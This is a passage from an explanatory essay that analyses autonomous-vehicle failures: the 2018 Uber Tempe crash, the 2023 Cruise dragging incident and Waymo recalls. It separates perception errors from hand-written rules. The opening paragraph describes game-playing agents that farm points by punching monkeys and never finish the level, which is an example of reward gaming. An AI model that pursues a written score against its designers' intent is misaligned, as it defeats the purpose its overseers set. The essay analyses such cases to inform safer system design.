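People can also make mistakes in the part they write by hand. In Kangaroo, another game that Delfosse and colleagues used, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and free her joey from monkeys. The game awards more points for punching monkeys, so the agents stayed at the bottom and punched. Training had taught them to pursue the score as it was written, and a planner with a hand-written instruction to maximise that score would do the same. When the researchers added a reward for moving towards the joey, the agents completed the level.

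## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

Hand-written rules also played a part in what The Independent calls the first fatal collision involving a fully autonomous car. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She died at the scene. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and software, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's records of what it had detected, predicted and planned, and set them out second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

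In *Inside a Self-driving Uber*, Uber engineer Matt Ranney described the software as a chain of stages. Perception combined data from radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a type and a track of its movements. Ranney called this stage "mostly learned models", and it was trained on street scenes in which people had drawn boxes around objects. Prediction forecast where each object would be over the next several seconds. Planning chose a path that avoided those places and obeyed traffic laws, and a last stage turned the path into steering, braking and acceleration. Ranney's slides, which show the same chain, date from twelve days before the crash.

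Ranney described prediction as part hand-coded and part learned, and papers by Uber's own researchers suggest the same mix. Djuric, Radosavljevic and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty-aware Short-term Motion Prediction of Traffic Actors for Autonomous Driving*, wrote that most self-driving systems in use relied on engineered prediction. A month later, Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks*, called the group's earlier learned predictor "deployed". The NTSB presents the forecasting rules that mattered in Tempe as features of the design, which suggests that people wrote them, though the agency doesn't say so outright.

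### What the software did with a label

Once perception had labelled an object, the software assigned it a typical goal. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to drive along that lane. The software used this goal and the object's *tracking history*, the list of places where it had already been, to forecast its path.

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, when an object's label changed, the software dropped its tracking history and started again from the goal that went with the new label. The software gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as standing still. It counted them as obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path.

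The system also assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the car couldn't even label someone a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and one sentence in the NTSB's final report suggests the same. But according to that report's analysis, the system could identify pedestrians and never gave them the goal of jaywalking. It could still predict a mid-block crossing from a person's speed and direction if the label "pedestrian" stayed constant. If IEEE Spectrum is right, a written restriction kept the system from labelling Herzberg a pedestrian. The NTSB's analysis, which fits the detailed description better, implies that perception failed to recognise her.

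### The last 5.6 seconds

Herzberg was walking from the central median towards the right-hand side of the road, and the car was approaching in the right lane. The table lists the labels. Its distances are calculated from the car's recorded speeds. For the two distances that the NTSB reports, this method gives figures two to three metres longer.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast path | Distance left |
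|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 110 m |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | 102 m |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | 82 m |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | 76 m |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane | 74 to 52 m |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | 50 m |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | 48 m |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | 28 m |
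| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 22 m |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 4 m |

So the sensors did detect her. For most of this time, the software had an object in the right place but kept reclassifying it and changing its predicted path.

Each time the software changed its label for the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, which were the evidence that she was crossing. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it had labelled her a vehicle and had only 0.3 seconds of history. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers less than half a metre in that time, which is too little to contradict the assumption that vehicles follow lanes. If the software had kept everything since the first radar detection, it would have had 1.7 seconds of history and more than two metres of sideways movement. Five months after the crash, Djuric and colleagues cited the idea "that traffic always follows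 lanes" as an example of an unrealistic assumption in hand-engineered prediction.

At 1.5 seconds, the label went back to "other", and the object was now partly in the car's lane. Because the software treated the object as stationary, it planned to steer around it on the right, the side Herzberg was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency.

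### One second without braking

Under the emergency rules, the car could brake at no more than 7 m/s², and its braking could increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second (a *jerk* limit of 5 m/s³). An emergency was any situation in which avoiding a collision would require exceeding either limit.

In an emergency, the software first suppressed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". It did not alert the operator when this began. Uber told investigators it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During that second, the software would check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator would take over. If the danger remained, the car would brake up to its limits, but only if that would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually.

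Anyone who read these rules together could have noticed that they left very little room for hard braking. An emergency, by definition, already required more than the limits allowed, and a second later the car would be closer and usually need even more. It could brake to its limits only if the other party had moved away during that second or the hazard turned out to be smaller than it had looked.

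The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator took the wheel 0.18 seconds later. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed from about 44 mph mainly because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

### Could the car have stopped?

At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 44.6 mph, or about 20 m/s. If the software had forecast at that moment that Herzberg would walk into the car's lane, the stopping distance under the software's own limits would have had two parts.

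Braking takes 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to build up to the maximum. During that time, the car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s, so it is still moving at 15.1 m/s, and it covers

20 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³)/6 = 25.7 m

It then brakes at a steady 7 m/s² and covers another

15.1² / (2 × 7) = 16.3 m

The car would have needed a total of 42 metres to stop and had about 50, leaving some eight metres to spare. Since such a stop was within both limits, the situation would not have counted as an emergency, and the one-second wait would not have applied. At that speed, the car would have covered the spare distance in about 0.4 seconds, so the deadline for braking under the existing rules was around 2.2 seconds before impact.

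The car could stop in a shorter distance than its software allowed. Tempe police calculated an average deceleration of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², from tests on that stretch of road. With full braking from the first instant, the stopping distance from 20 m/s is 20²/(2 × 9), or about 22 metres. The software's slow build-up of braking accounts for roughly two thirds of the difference between 22 and 42 metres, and its lower maximum braking accounts for the rest.

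Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. The next table also includes that limit, assuming the maximum of 7 m/s² stayed in place. Each speed is how fast the car would have been going when it reached the point of impact.

| Braking starts | Distance left | 7 m/s², jerk limit 5 | 7 m/s², jerk limit 20 | 0.92 g at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 s before impact | 50 m | Stops in 42 m | Stops in 32 m | Stops in 22 m |
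| 1.5 s before impact | 28 m | 30 mph | 14 mph | Stops in 21 m |
| 1.2 s before impact | 22 m | 35 mph | 23 mph | Stops in 21 m, in theory |

These calculations assume a level road, a computer and brakes that respond instantly, and a car that releases its brakes abruptly once it stops (easing them off within the original jerk limit would add about half a metre). The assumption of instant response matters most in the bottom right-hand corner, where the margin is smaller than the error in the distances. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, full braking from that point would have reduced the impact speed to just under 20 mph, about half the actual impact speed.

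But the car did not have to stop completely. Any braking would have delayed its arrival and given Herzberg more time to get out of its lane.

### Which part failed?

Better perception would probably have been enough, without changing any rule. If the software had labeled her a pedestrian shortly before 2.6 seconds and kept that label, it could have forecast the crossing from her movement. After a change of label, it needed 0.1 to 0.3 seconds to forecast a moving path again, which would have used up only part of the 0.4-second margin.

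Better rules would also have been enough, even with the same labels. The software could have detected that the object was moving steadily across the road without identifying it. According to Djuric and colleagues, the standard engineered method projects an object's recent motion forward and works well over short periods. Cui and colleagues measured the average error of such a method for vehicles at 0.54 metres one second ahead and 10.58 metres six seconds ahead. Such a forecast, based on an unbroken history, would have had a good chance of predicting before the deadline that Herzberg would enter the car's lane. Even without one, full braking 1.5 seconds before impact, when something was already partly in the lane, could have prevented the crash.

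Learned perception and the hand-written rules each missed a chance to prevent the crash, and if either had worked, the pedestrian would probably have survived. Responsibility therefore can't be split between them into separate shares that add up to the whole. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, classes the crash as a breakdown between perceiving and acting, made worse by weak oversight. That is fair, but it leaves out the forecasting step, where an uncertain label became a confident prediction of where she would go.

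Uber also knew about jaywalkers. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. The company trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers. Uber's staff therefore knew enough to find this gap by reading the rules, but it was still there on the night of the crash.

Two other safeguards were missing. One was the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies said this was because both sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't choose between competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash and found that its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of them the car avoided Herzberg, because slowing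 down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The real system might have done worse, because Volvo assumed ideal sensors and the car was going slightly faster than the pedestrian function's top speed of 43 mph. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy and a standard car of the same model, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

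The operator, the last safeguard, was streaming a television programme on her phone and spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and The Independent reports that she later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. An attentive driver would have had a clear view of Herzberg and, by the NTSB's estimate, two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond. The agency put the deadline for full braking at about two seconds before impact. That deadline looks cautious, because it seems to allow for the whole 2.1 seconds that a stop takes, and a braking car covers only half the distance in that time that it would at a steady speed.

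The operator was not solely to blame. Under the emergency rule, she had to act within one second, but the car didn't alert her when that second began. The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are poor at watching for rare failures in a machine that usually works. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months before the crash, and its managers rarely checked video of the remaining one. The NTSB counted these decisions among the contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

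### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and started again in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed the rules as follows:

- The software kept an object's tracking history when its label changed.
- It could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer waited one second before emergency braking.
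- It braked in an emergency even if that would only make the collision less severe.
- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.

Uber also began leaving Volvo's emergency braking on. It moved its radars to another frequency, and the two companies worked out when each system's braking command should take priority. Uber put a second person back in the front seat, and a camera triggered a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Another developer has since bought Uber's self-driving unit, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

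Most of the technical changes are edits to rules, which people could make without collecting new photographs. Faults in perception usually take different work to fix. In his talk, Ranney described a case from Pittsburgh in which a car planned to pass too close to someone getting out of a parked vehicle. It had detected the person but not the open door, so the team labelled more data, retrained the detector and replayed the recordings to check that the new path left enough room.

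Uber also ran the Tempe sensor data through its September 2018 software. The new version labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, from 88 metres away, and correctly forecast that she would cross. It would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, when stopping would have required an average deceleration of about 2.6 m/s², little more than a third of the old maximum.

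The simulation is good evidence that the new software would have handled this crash, but it can't show which change was responsible. The new version improved the labels, forecasts and braking rules together, and with a correct label at 4.5 seconds the emergency rules would never have applied. Uber also reported that dropping the one-second wait had not caused more false alarms, but it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph, and the original worry was about a car driving at 45 mph.

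### Was it a mistaken objective?

The car had no goal of hitting anyone. It was programmed to change its plan whenever it forecast that something would cross its path, and a correct forecast 2.6 seconds before impact would have made it stop under the same rules. At least on paper, the case passes the same test as the football camera in Inverness, because correcting what the system perceived would have fixed its behaviour without changing the rule. The misperception was also a passive error, since labelling her wrongly served no objective in the software.

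The mistaken goal in the software was the one its rules assigned to Herzberg. They treated her as a vehicle, and then as a bicycle, whose goal was to travel north along its lane. This was a wrong prediction about what another person would do, but like the weeding robot's failure to recognize hands, it can look like indifference. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, a bystander could not have distinguished this car from one whose goals gave no weight to people crossing between junctions.

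In the last 1.2 seconds, the software still had the wrong label for Herzberg, but it correctly placed her in the car's lane and registered an imminent collision. It then withheld the brakes, first because of the one-second wait and afterwards because braking could no longer prevent the collision entirely. That second condition treats a crash at 20 mph as no better than one at 39 mph, although a pedestrian is much more likely to survive the slower one. Uber's engineers surely didn't believe the two were equally bad. They were trying to keep the car from braking for false alarms, but the car followed the rule exactly as they wrote it. That hand-written condition is the closest thing in this car to a mistaken objective.

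## Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. The car stopped after the collision, but then drove on with the woman trapped underneath. In the Uber crash, by contrast, the car had failed to brake in time. Cruise was a subsidiary of General Motors.

Cruise (2024) later released the most detailed account of the crash, an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, both hired by Cruise. Stanford CIS (2024), a university centre for internet law, cautions that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merges the timelines in the two documents and advises readers to assume that both show Cruise in the best possible light. Even so,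 both contain much that is unfavourable to Cruise.

### From the crosswalk to the first stop

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove toward the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where a pedestrian soon began to cross against her signal. The robotaxi's software had been tracking her for half a minute. Its learned prediction model forecast that she would be out of the way in time, so the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in its lane. The forecast was right, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to take care, and normally to slow down, when approaching someone in a crosswalk.

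She then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The robotaxi's forecasts now had the Nissan and the pedestrian on paths that could collide, but the software compared those paths only with the robotaxi's route, not with each other. The Nissan struck her at 21.7 mph, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

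Exponent concludes that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision. But Exponent's own stopping-distance calculation shows that the car could have avoided her completely if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed 6.5 metres ahead of it. The Nissan had hit her about two seconds before she landed. The software sent the braking command 0.25 seconds before impact. The table shows what followed.

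| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side collision |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control steps in as her body resists the car's motion |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotations makes the software begin a stop |
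| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) at up to 7.7 mph and stopped with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

### How the software lost her

Within a second after the Nissan hit the woman, the software was tracking her only intermittently. It last labelled her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The robotaxi braked because it detected "occupied space" ahead, meaning something on the road that it couldn't identify.

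To work out which side of the car had been hit, the software looked up where its tracks had placed nearby objects just before the impact. By then she was so low and so close that the car hid most of her from the lidar sensors, which could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The resulting track wrongly placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

Changing labels were a major cause of the Tempe crash, but in San Francisco the label made no difference to what the car did after the collision. Cruise's software treated everything the car hit as a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, unless it was a motor vehicle or another large object. It therefore responded as if the car had hit a person, but it was wrong about where the person was.

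The car also had several chances to correct the mistake. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. The car's other systems registered a wheel running over something and then having trouble turning. Koopman describes the car as behaving as if it had forgotten her, although it had tracked her for more than 35 seconds and she had disappeared right in front of it.

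The car finally stopped because a separate rule for mechanical faults reacted to a mismatch between the wheels, not because the software had found her. That rule used no concept of a person. It probably kept her from being dragged much farther, since the pull-over rule let the car travel up to 100 feet in search of a place to stop.

### A sensible rule for a different accident

After a serious collision, Cruise's software had the car make an emergency stop and stay where it was. After a milder one, the car made an "outermost lane stop", pulling over to the edge of the road. The software chose a response based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. The exact criteria are redacted in the published analysis, but it refers to documents in which Cruise defined and justified them, so the software was almost certainly following a written rule. It is unclear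 whether the step that located the impact was learned or hand-coded, but it relied on the perception module's tracks, which were wrong.

| Input to the rule | What the software recorded | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a collision? | Yes | Yes |
| What did the car hit? | A presumed vulnerable road user | A pedestrian |
| Where was the impact? | Side | Front |
| Was the car already in the outermost lane? | No | Yes |

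The last error came from the car's stored map, which mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. With a correct map, the first stop would have met the rule's location requirement, and the car would probably have stayed there. So the pull-over required two false inputs, only one of which came from the sensors.

If a cyclist had clipped the door and fallen clear of the car, pulling over would have been reasonable, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or delay an ambulance. California requires driverless cars to be able to bring themselves to a safe stop, which the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Cruise had also been heavily criticized for stranded robotaxis that blocked traffic, and Koopman suspects this gave the company a more immediate reason to clear the road.

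Following the rule, the car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping and kept driving when the body of the woman underneath held it back. To a bystander, the car would have seemed to care more about clearing the lane than about her. By the equivalence argument, a car that did have that goal and a perfect record of her position would have done the same.

This makes the case closer to a mistaken objective than the Tempe case was. Uber's car seemed indifferent because it did too little, whereas Cruise's car actively pursued an end that nobody would have wanted in that situation. It still was not goal misgeneralization, because that end did not come from training. Correct perception would also have prevented the pullover without any change to the rule. Exponent found that the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop because it had recorded a side collision. The perception error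 was also passive.

### Should the car have been allowed to move?

Koopman blames the rule as well as the car's perception. The car had probably just hit a pedestrian and lost track of her, yet the rule let it drive off without finding out where she was. He argues that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be underneath. At the least, he says, this car should have needed permission to move from Cruise's remote staff.

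Getting that permission would not have taken long. The staff, who were in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. One of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Another saw that the car was already pulling over. Fortune (2024) reports that the software had recorded a side collision and started the manoeuvre by the time a three-second video of the crash reached their screens. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* concludes that waiting for remote confirmation would have prevented the dragging.

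A simple calculation supports Koopman. Let p be the probability that someone is under the car, D the harm of dragging them, and B the harm of blocking the lane until a person has looked at the video. Moving is better only if

p × D < B, or p < B / D

If dragging someone is a thousand times worse than blocking a lane for a minute, the car should move only when the chance that someone is underneath is below one in a thousand. No reasonable estimate could have been that low just after the car had hit a presumed pedestrian and lost track of her. But the impact location used to choose the response was only front, rear, left or right, so a result of "side" included no estimate of how likely it was to be wrong.

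It makes sense to limit how long the car waits, because a car that always stays put will sometimes stop in a dangerous place, and remote staff can be slow or lose their connection. But that doesn't justify moving off after a twentieth of a second. Exponent concedes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

The two readings are compatible. The misperception explains why the car pulled over, and the rule explains why a single misplaced track could have such severe consequences. For an engineer, the fault in the rule is the more useful finding. Cruise could hardly have foreseen a pedestrian being thrown over a Nissan, but it could have known that its lidar detects objects poorly next to and underneath the car. A rule that relies on perception in that area is bad even if it would work with perfect perception.

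The concept missing from the car's perception was that of any object being underneath it. Distinguishing a person from another object there would not have helped, because the rule already treated unidentified objects as people. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because Cruise had not told it about the pull-over at their first meeting. Cruise's chief legal officer summed up the DMV's main concern as the car's failure to distinguish between a person and another object underneath it.

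### What the recall changed

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) places the defect in the collision detection subsystem, which detects a collision and chooses the response. The car might pull over when it should stay put, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. With Cruise's update to the subsystem, the car "would have remained stationary during the October 2 incident".

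The filing therefore describes the remedy as a change in what the car does, and mentions no improvement in tracking a tumbling body or seeing under the car. The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers had asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve the detection of pedestrians in places such as underneath the vehicle. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided that the data didn't justify grounding it.

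The most natural reading is that Cruise adapted the rule to a blind spot it had not removed, but the documents don't quite prove this. The same subsystem classifies impacts and decides whether the car stays put, so the update could have made it better at telling front impacts from side impacts, made the car stay put after more kinds of impact, or both. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) lists the cause of the defect as "not reported".

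Changing the rule so that the car stays put after any collision with a possible pedestrian would have required far less from perception. The software would only have had to detect the collision and rule out that the car had hit another vehicle, and it got both right. It got the location of the impact and the edge of the lane wrong, but these would no longer have mattered. The drawback is that the car would block the road more often.

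Ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal the problem. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with the old subsystem once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven a little over five million in total. If the risk is the same for every mile, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is between about 5% and 40%. Someone might have found the problem without any driving by comparing the pull-over rule with a diagram of the lidar's blind spots.

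The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, was already investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. In *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023), the agency defined a "collision response incident" as one in which the car both fails to keep detecting and correctly classifying a road user or object and fails to respond appropriately. It asked Cruise to describe in detail every relevant software change. *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation, describes the recall only as addressing the car's behaviour after a collision. By then Cruise had ceased operations, and none of its automated cars were on public roads.

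## Waymo, Tesla and Mobileye: how much of driving is still written by hand

The Uber and Cruise cars paired learned perception with rules that people had largely written. Since then, the industry has come to rely on training for much more of driving. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent Alphabet, had 4,488 driverless cars in November 2026. Tesla sells a system that drives while a human supervises, and the Israeli company Mobileye supplies driving technology to carmakers. None of the three publishes its source code, so the evidence for what is still hand-written comes from the companies' descriptions and, in Waymo's case, its reports to regulators about failures.

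### Why planning became learned

A traditional planner forecasts where others will go and then searches for a path that avoids them. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) explains why this fails in a crowd. As the crowd gets denser, the forecasts cover every possible path, and the robot stops where a person would have walked through. More accurate forecasts of each individual don't solve the problem, because people make room for one another, and where they go depends partly on what the robot does. A driver merging into heavy traffic relies on the same cooperation, and it is hard to specify by hand how far another driver will give way.

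Trade-offs are hard to write down too. In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, gave the example of a large puddle covering the car's lane while the oncoming lane is visibly empty. A car with a rule against entering the oncoming lane would drive through the water. A cost function could allow the detour, but someone would have to decide how heavily to penalize driving through a puddle, and the right penalty changes with the depth of the water and the view ahead.

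Tesla chose to stop writing such rules. In early 2024 it began giving customers version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. According to the release notes, a single network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. Tesla says the system now drives end to end, as NVIDIA's steering network did. The network can also output the locations of objects and occupied space, which helps engineers understand it, but its driving doesn't have to depend on those outputs.

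Waymo's earlier *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) kept a separate perception module and trained a network to plan from its output, much as the Pong agents learned to play from a list of objects. Imitating 30 million examples of human driving was not enough. The researchers also had to create synthetic examples of the car drifting off course or colliding, because good drivers seldom demonstrate how to recover from a mistake.

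In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo describes a large model that perceives the scene, forecasts other people's movements and proposes a path. Its parts exchange named objects and road features as well as unnamed learned codes, and Waymo can train all the parts together. A separate layer in the car then checks the proposed path, but Waymo's description doesn't include that layer's rules.

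Learned planners did not outperform hand-written ones in every test. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that a fairly simple rule-based planner drove better in closed-loop simulation than the learned planners they compared it with. But the other cars in the simulation either replayed recordings or followed a simple rule, so the test involved little of the negotiation with other drivers that hand-written planners have trouble with.

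### What Waymo's recalls reveal

When a US manufacturer recalls a product, it has to describe the defect to NHTSA. Waymo's descriptions are brief, but several distinguish what the car detected from what it did next.

| Recall | Cars | What happened | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility pole, June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a pole while pulling over | Perception and map |
| Gates and chains, May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit barriers | Detection or response |
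| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars stopped, then drove on too soon | Prediction and priorities |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | A car slowed for water but didn't stop | Response |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered construction zones | Perception, priorities or both |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed lanes | Not yet clear |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars didn't stay stopped for police signals | Probably keeping track of the officer |

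A Waymo car hit a utility pole in an alley in Phoenix. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions for such a crash: the pole is within the boundaries of the road, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the driving surface; the perception system gives it a low "damage score"; it is in the car's intended path; and there is nothing else nearby that the car would avoid. A blog post, *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), suggests that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that pulling over into an area the map showed as safe exposed the fault. The post also asks how a low damage score for utility poles got through reviews, simulation and road tests.

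A damage score is a strange output for a perception system. "Pole" describes what is there, but "low damage" is a judgement about how much it matters if the car hits it, which would normally belong in the cost function. It is unclear from the filing whether Waymo trained the score from examples. If it did, part of the car's priorities came from training, even if people wrote the rule that used the score. Confining learning to perception does little to keep goals hand-specified if the perception module also rates how bad outcomes are.

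The collisions with gates and chains are harder to classify. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes them to how its software detected the object or how it responded, without separating the two. NHTSA had cited seven collisions, and Waymo told the agency about nine more. None caused an injury.

The flood case is much clearer. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. Better perception would not have helped much, because the fault was in how the car responded to the water it had already detected.

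### School buses

Drivers in Texas must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars were stopping or slowing for buses and then driving past while the lights were still flashing. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. This feature had caused no such problem until Waymo released new software in August that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to get out of the way.

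The cars recognised the buses but misjudged who was in whose way, so a feature meant as a courtesy caused a traffic violation. An engineer who read only the feature's description would not have seen the change, because it was in the predictions the feature depended on. The filing doesn't state whether people wrote the feature as code or trained it into a network, but a written rule would have the same problem.

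Better predictions would apparently have been enough to fix the problem, since the earlier software had the same feature without the same behaviour. But Waymo changed the priorities, so that staying stopped for a flashing school bus took precedence over getting out of another vehicle's way. A wrong prediction alone should then no longer set the car moving. The same kind of change would have kept Cruise's car from moving off.

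Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made the updates. Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about a letter in which the district documented 19 incidents. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, acknowledged in a statement that the cars' behaviour "should be better".

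An incident in Austin the following January looked the same but had a different cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then queried Waymo's remote staff about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with its stop arms still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

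This time a person made the perception error. The car's decision was reasonable given that person's answer, and a rule that allows driving on when there are no active signals would not have needed changing.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to review whether the recall had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. At least one had a cause that changing the courtesy feature could not have fixed.

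### Closed lanes and police signals

Waymo's freeway failures involved both halves of the design. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars did not recognise the signs, which is a failure of perception. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says these cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both.

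Waymo's fix improved recognition of construction zones and raised their priority over other hazards. It also made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. This last change requires less accurate perception, because the car can respond before it has firmly identified the zone.

Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. There were no collisions. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the company was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall.

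One Waymo car also tried to overtake a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan points out that a driver who has never heard of this manoeuvre will still stay behind the police. He argues that driving is as much social behaviour as rule-following, and that companies will have to handle its many odd cases as they come up.

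A car can detect the police cars, their lights and the free shoulder without having the concept "the police are holding us back". People could add that concept to a written rule's vocabulary, but only once they had thought of it. Hogan's argument is therefore strong against writing everything by hand. But Waymo's car didn't stay behind the police either, despite its learned planning.

The second November recall followed a collision at an intersection where someone was directing traffic by hand. The car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. If the car moved because it could no longer see the officer, the problem was memory. An order to stop still applies when a passing truck hides the officer, but a rule based only on the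 signals currently in view would no longer keep the car stopped. Waymo completed an update on 6 November.

### Rules about where to drive

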